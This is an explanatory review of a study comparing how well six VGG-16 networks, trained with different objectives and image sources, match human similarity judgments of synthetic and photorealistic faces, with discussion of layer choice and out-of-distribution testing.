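The network trained to identify real people came second to last, which is surprising because its training required it to recognise a person from different angles. Guo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that identification networks depend heavily on cues that change with viewpoint. But the objective cannot be the whole explanation, because the network trained to identify invented people did significantly better on both random and controversial faces. That network's training images came from the same graphics model as the test faces.

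### Photorealistic faces

The networks ranked differently again on the StyleGAN3 faces, which have realistic skin, hair, lighting and backgrounds. The identification network trained on photographs performed best on random faces. On controversial faces, it tied for first with the object-naming network, well ahead of the rest. The photograph-trained autoencoder, which had done well on turned faces, came last on the controversial ones.

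This fall may have occurred because an autoencoder has to represent the background to rebuild the image, whereas participants were told to ignore it. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that rebuilding pixels forces the network to encode low-level detail that matters little to people. The Basel faces had no varied backgrounds, which may have hidden this weakness.

Optimising the faces usually enlarged differences between the networks without changing their order much. In the one clear exception, inverse rendering beat synthetic identification by 0.10 on random photorealistic faces but lost to it by 0.09 on controversial ones, and both differences were significant. The order of two networks can therefore depend on how researchers choose the faces, even when the same generator produces them.

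### Three leaders, all far from the ceiling

Across all six conditions combined, the networks trained on object naming, face identification from photographs, and inverse rendering matched human judgments better than the other three and did not differ significantly from one another. Guo and colleagues argue that these three all emphasize stable properties of a face or object over incidental ones such as lighting. Object naming had the highest average of all, so it is unlikely that only a face-specific objective can produce human-like judgments of faces.

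Inverse rendering's place among the three leaders is less secure than that of the other two. The combined ranking gives each condition equal weight, so the Basel faces make up two-thirds of the total. Inverse rendering did well on those but much less well on photorealistic faces. If the photorealistic faces had counted for half, it would have been about 0.06 behind the other two leaders. Even in the original ranking, it led the photograph-trained autoencoder by only 0.025.

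Every network was significantly below the ceiling in every condition. On average, the best network was 0.443 below it, three times the distance between the best and worst networks. This is partly because controversial faces are chosen to make networks fail, and Golan and colleagues advise using scores on such faces to compare models, not as absolute measures of accuracy. But the networks also fell far short on random faces that were turned or photorealistic, so their near-success on random frontal faces seems to have come from an easy test.

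### Real and synthetic training images

Two of the objectives, identification and autoencoding, each had one model trained on photographs and another trained on synthetic faces. Averaged over all conditions, training on photographs improved the match by 0.045 for identification and 0.104 for autoencoding. It even helped on some of the synthetic test faces, such as the controversial frontal faces, where the autoencoder trained on photographs scored 0.22 higher than the one trained on synthetic faces.

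But the benefit was inconsistent. Of the 12 comparisons (two objectives in six conditions), photographs significantly helped in six, made no reliable difference in four and significantly hurt in two. Both losses were on turned faces, where identification was worse by 0.10 on random pairs and 0.19 on controversial ones. For autoencoding, photographs gave no advantage on photorealistic faces, where one might have expected the largest advantage.

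Guo and colleagues suggest that synthetic faces lack details people rely on, such as hair, realistic skin and complicated lighting. Identifying the synthetic faces may also have been too easy. The network trained on them identified 99.95% of new images correctly, compared with 95.7% for the one trained on photographs, so it may have needed to learn less about faces. The two networks' training images were also randomly altered in different ways, such as by blurring, which could account for some of the difference.

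### Comparisons that isolate the objective

Two pairs of networks learned from the same images with different objectives, and they give the most direct evidence about what an objective contributes.

The first two networks were trained on the 3.3 million synthetic faces. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct each image, and the inverse-rendering network learned to recover the parameters used to generate it. The inverse-rendering network matched human judgments significantly better in four of the six conditions, by as much as 0.32 on controversial turned faces, and the autoencoder was never significantly better. Because both networks had the same architecture and training images, the advantage must come from the objective or from details of training such as its length (120 passes through the images for inverse rendering and 30 for autoencoding).

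The second pair of networks learned from photographs of real people, one through identification and the other through autoencoding. The two tied on frontal faces. Autoencoding was ahead by 0.09 and 0.25 on turned faces, and identification was ahead by 0.29 and 0.27 on photorealistic ones. The objective clearly affected how human-like the network was, but the better objective depended on the test.

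The study included no untrained network, so it cannot show how much of the match comes from the VGG-16 architecture alone.

### Why the researchers did not fit the networks

Guo and colleagues didn't fit the networks to human judgments because they wanted to know whether objectives and training images are enough to produce human-like geometry. They warn that fitting can obscure what the original objective contributed, and cite the cortex study, in which reweighting removed the differences between nine networks, and Avitan and Golan's simulations. Storrs, Kriegeskorte and Golan each worked on this project and one of those two.

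Because the models were not fitted to human judgments, their distance from the ceiling could reflect either missing features or, as in the cortex study, features in the wrong proportions. A linear fit might therefore bring several of the six networks much closer to people, and might also change their ranking.

A fit would be most informative here if researchers estimated the weights on one kind of face and tested them on another. Weights fitted to frontal Basel faces might just favour features that suit such pictures, as happened when Peterson and colleagues moved weights between fruits and vegetables. If the same weights also improved the match on photorealistic faces, that would be better evidence that the network had the right features before the fit.

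### Choosing a layer is a small fit

Human judgments did affect the scores, but only through the choice of layer. Each network has 16 layers, and the researchers could not know beforehand which one to compare with people. For each participant, they used the layer that best matched the other 11 people who had judged the same set of faces.

Choosing the layer this way fits only one setting, with 16 possible values, which is far less than fitting a matrix with millions of entries. Leaving out the participant being scored keeps that person's quirks from influencing the choice. But the other participants arranged the same pairs, so the test holds out only people, not faces. A layer that happens to suit the 72 pairs in a set can therefore raise all 12 participants' scores.

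Mehta and Bonner chose a layer using one group of objects and reported its score on another, which is a stricter standard. Guo and colleagues could have done something similar, since they had 12 sets of each kind of face.

The best layer could be picked for each of the six networks, so this choice is unlikely to explain large differences between them. It matters more for interpreting a good score, because the best layer changed with the stimuli. Middle layers did best on frontal faces. They did worse on turned faces, where some networks matched human judgments best in an early layer and others in a late one. On photorealistic faces, the two leading networks did best in their late layers.

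A high combined score therefore shows that some layer matched human judgments fairly well for each of the three kinds of face, not that any one layer did so for all three. Guo and colleagues conclude that no single layer of these networks can correspond to the representation behind people's judgments, and they suggest that people may draw on both early and late stages of processing. If so, a good model would need a rule for combining layers, and estimating that rule would require some fitting.

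A simple out-of-distribution test would be to choose each network's layer on one kind of face and keep it for the others. Scores would be lower, and they would presumably drop most for the networks whose best layer varied most across kinds of face.

### Which tests are out of distribution

Guo and colleagues say they aim to test whether the networks generalise out of distribution to human behaviour. The test is out of distribution for all the networks in one sense, because none of them learned from similarity judgments. Whether the images are also out of distribution depends on the network.

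Random Basel faces come from the same graphics model as the training images of the three networks trained on synthetic images, so they are a held-out test for those networks but out of distribution for the ones trained on photographs. The test is especially close to inverse rendering's training task, which was to recover the same numbers that define the test faces. Golan and colleagues had already said that the conditions of their 2022 experiment were favourable to inverse rendering.

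With photorealistic faces, the advantage moves to the networks trained on photographs of people. Object naming is the only objective always tested outside its training domain, because ImageNet has people in some of its pictures but no category for faces. Its first place is therefore more impressive than its small lead suggests.

Controversial Basel faces are harder to classify. Each of the 398 numbers stays within a normal range, but a face can be near the limits of that range in many of them at once. When all the numbers are combined, a typical random face lies about 20 standard deviations from the average face, and the limits allow distances of almost 40. Some controversial faces may therefore be unlike anything in the synthetic training images, although the same face model generated both.

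Similarity between training and test images cannot explain every result. If it did, the photograph-trained autoencoder would have done better on photorealistic faces than on Basel ones, but it did worse. Similarity also cannot explain why inverse rendering beat the other two synthetic-trained networks on controversial frontal faces, since all three learned from the same graphics model. But it could explain much of inverse rendering's advantage over networks never trained on synthetic faces.

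### Missing combinations

The study covers six of the 12 possible combinations of four training objectives and three image sources. It pairs object naming only with ImageNet, so that objective's success could come from the object categories or from the variety of the photographs. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet would help separate these explanations.

The inverse rendering model was trained only on synthetic faces because nobody knows the exact shape, texture and lighting behind an ordinary photograph. If training on photographs would help inverse rendering as it usually helped the other objectives, the study underestimates how well inverse rendering can match human judgments. Training on faces from a more realistic graphics model could test this, since their shape, texture and lighting would still be known.

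The researchers also implemented each combination in only one way, training several copies that differed only in their random starting weights. A different kind of autoencoder, or a different weighting of the six groups in the inverse-rendering loss, might have changed the results, so a network's score is not conclusive evidence about its objective.

All six networks use VGG-16, which makes them easier to compare, but their ranking may not hold for other architectures. In VGG-16, information passes only forwards, from one layer to the next. The human visual system also sends signals back, which could help it separate a face's shape from the lighting over several steps. Guo and colleagues therefore want to repeat the comparison with recurrent networks, which can refine an estimate in this way. That would require new controversial faces, because the existing ones separate only the six networks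 used to make them.
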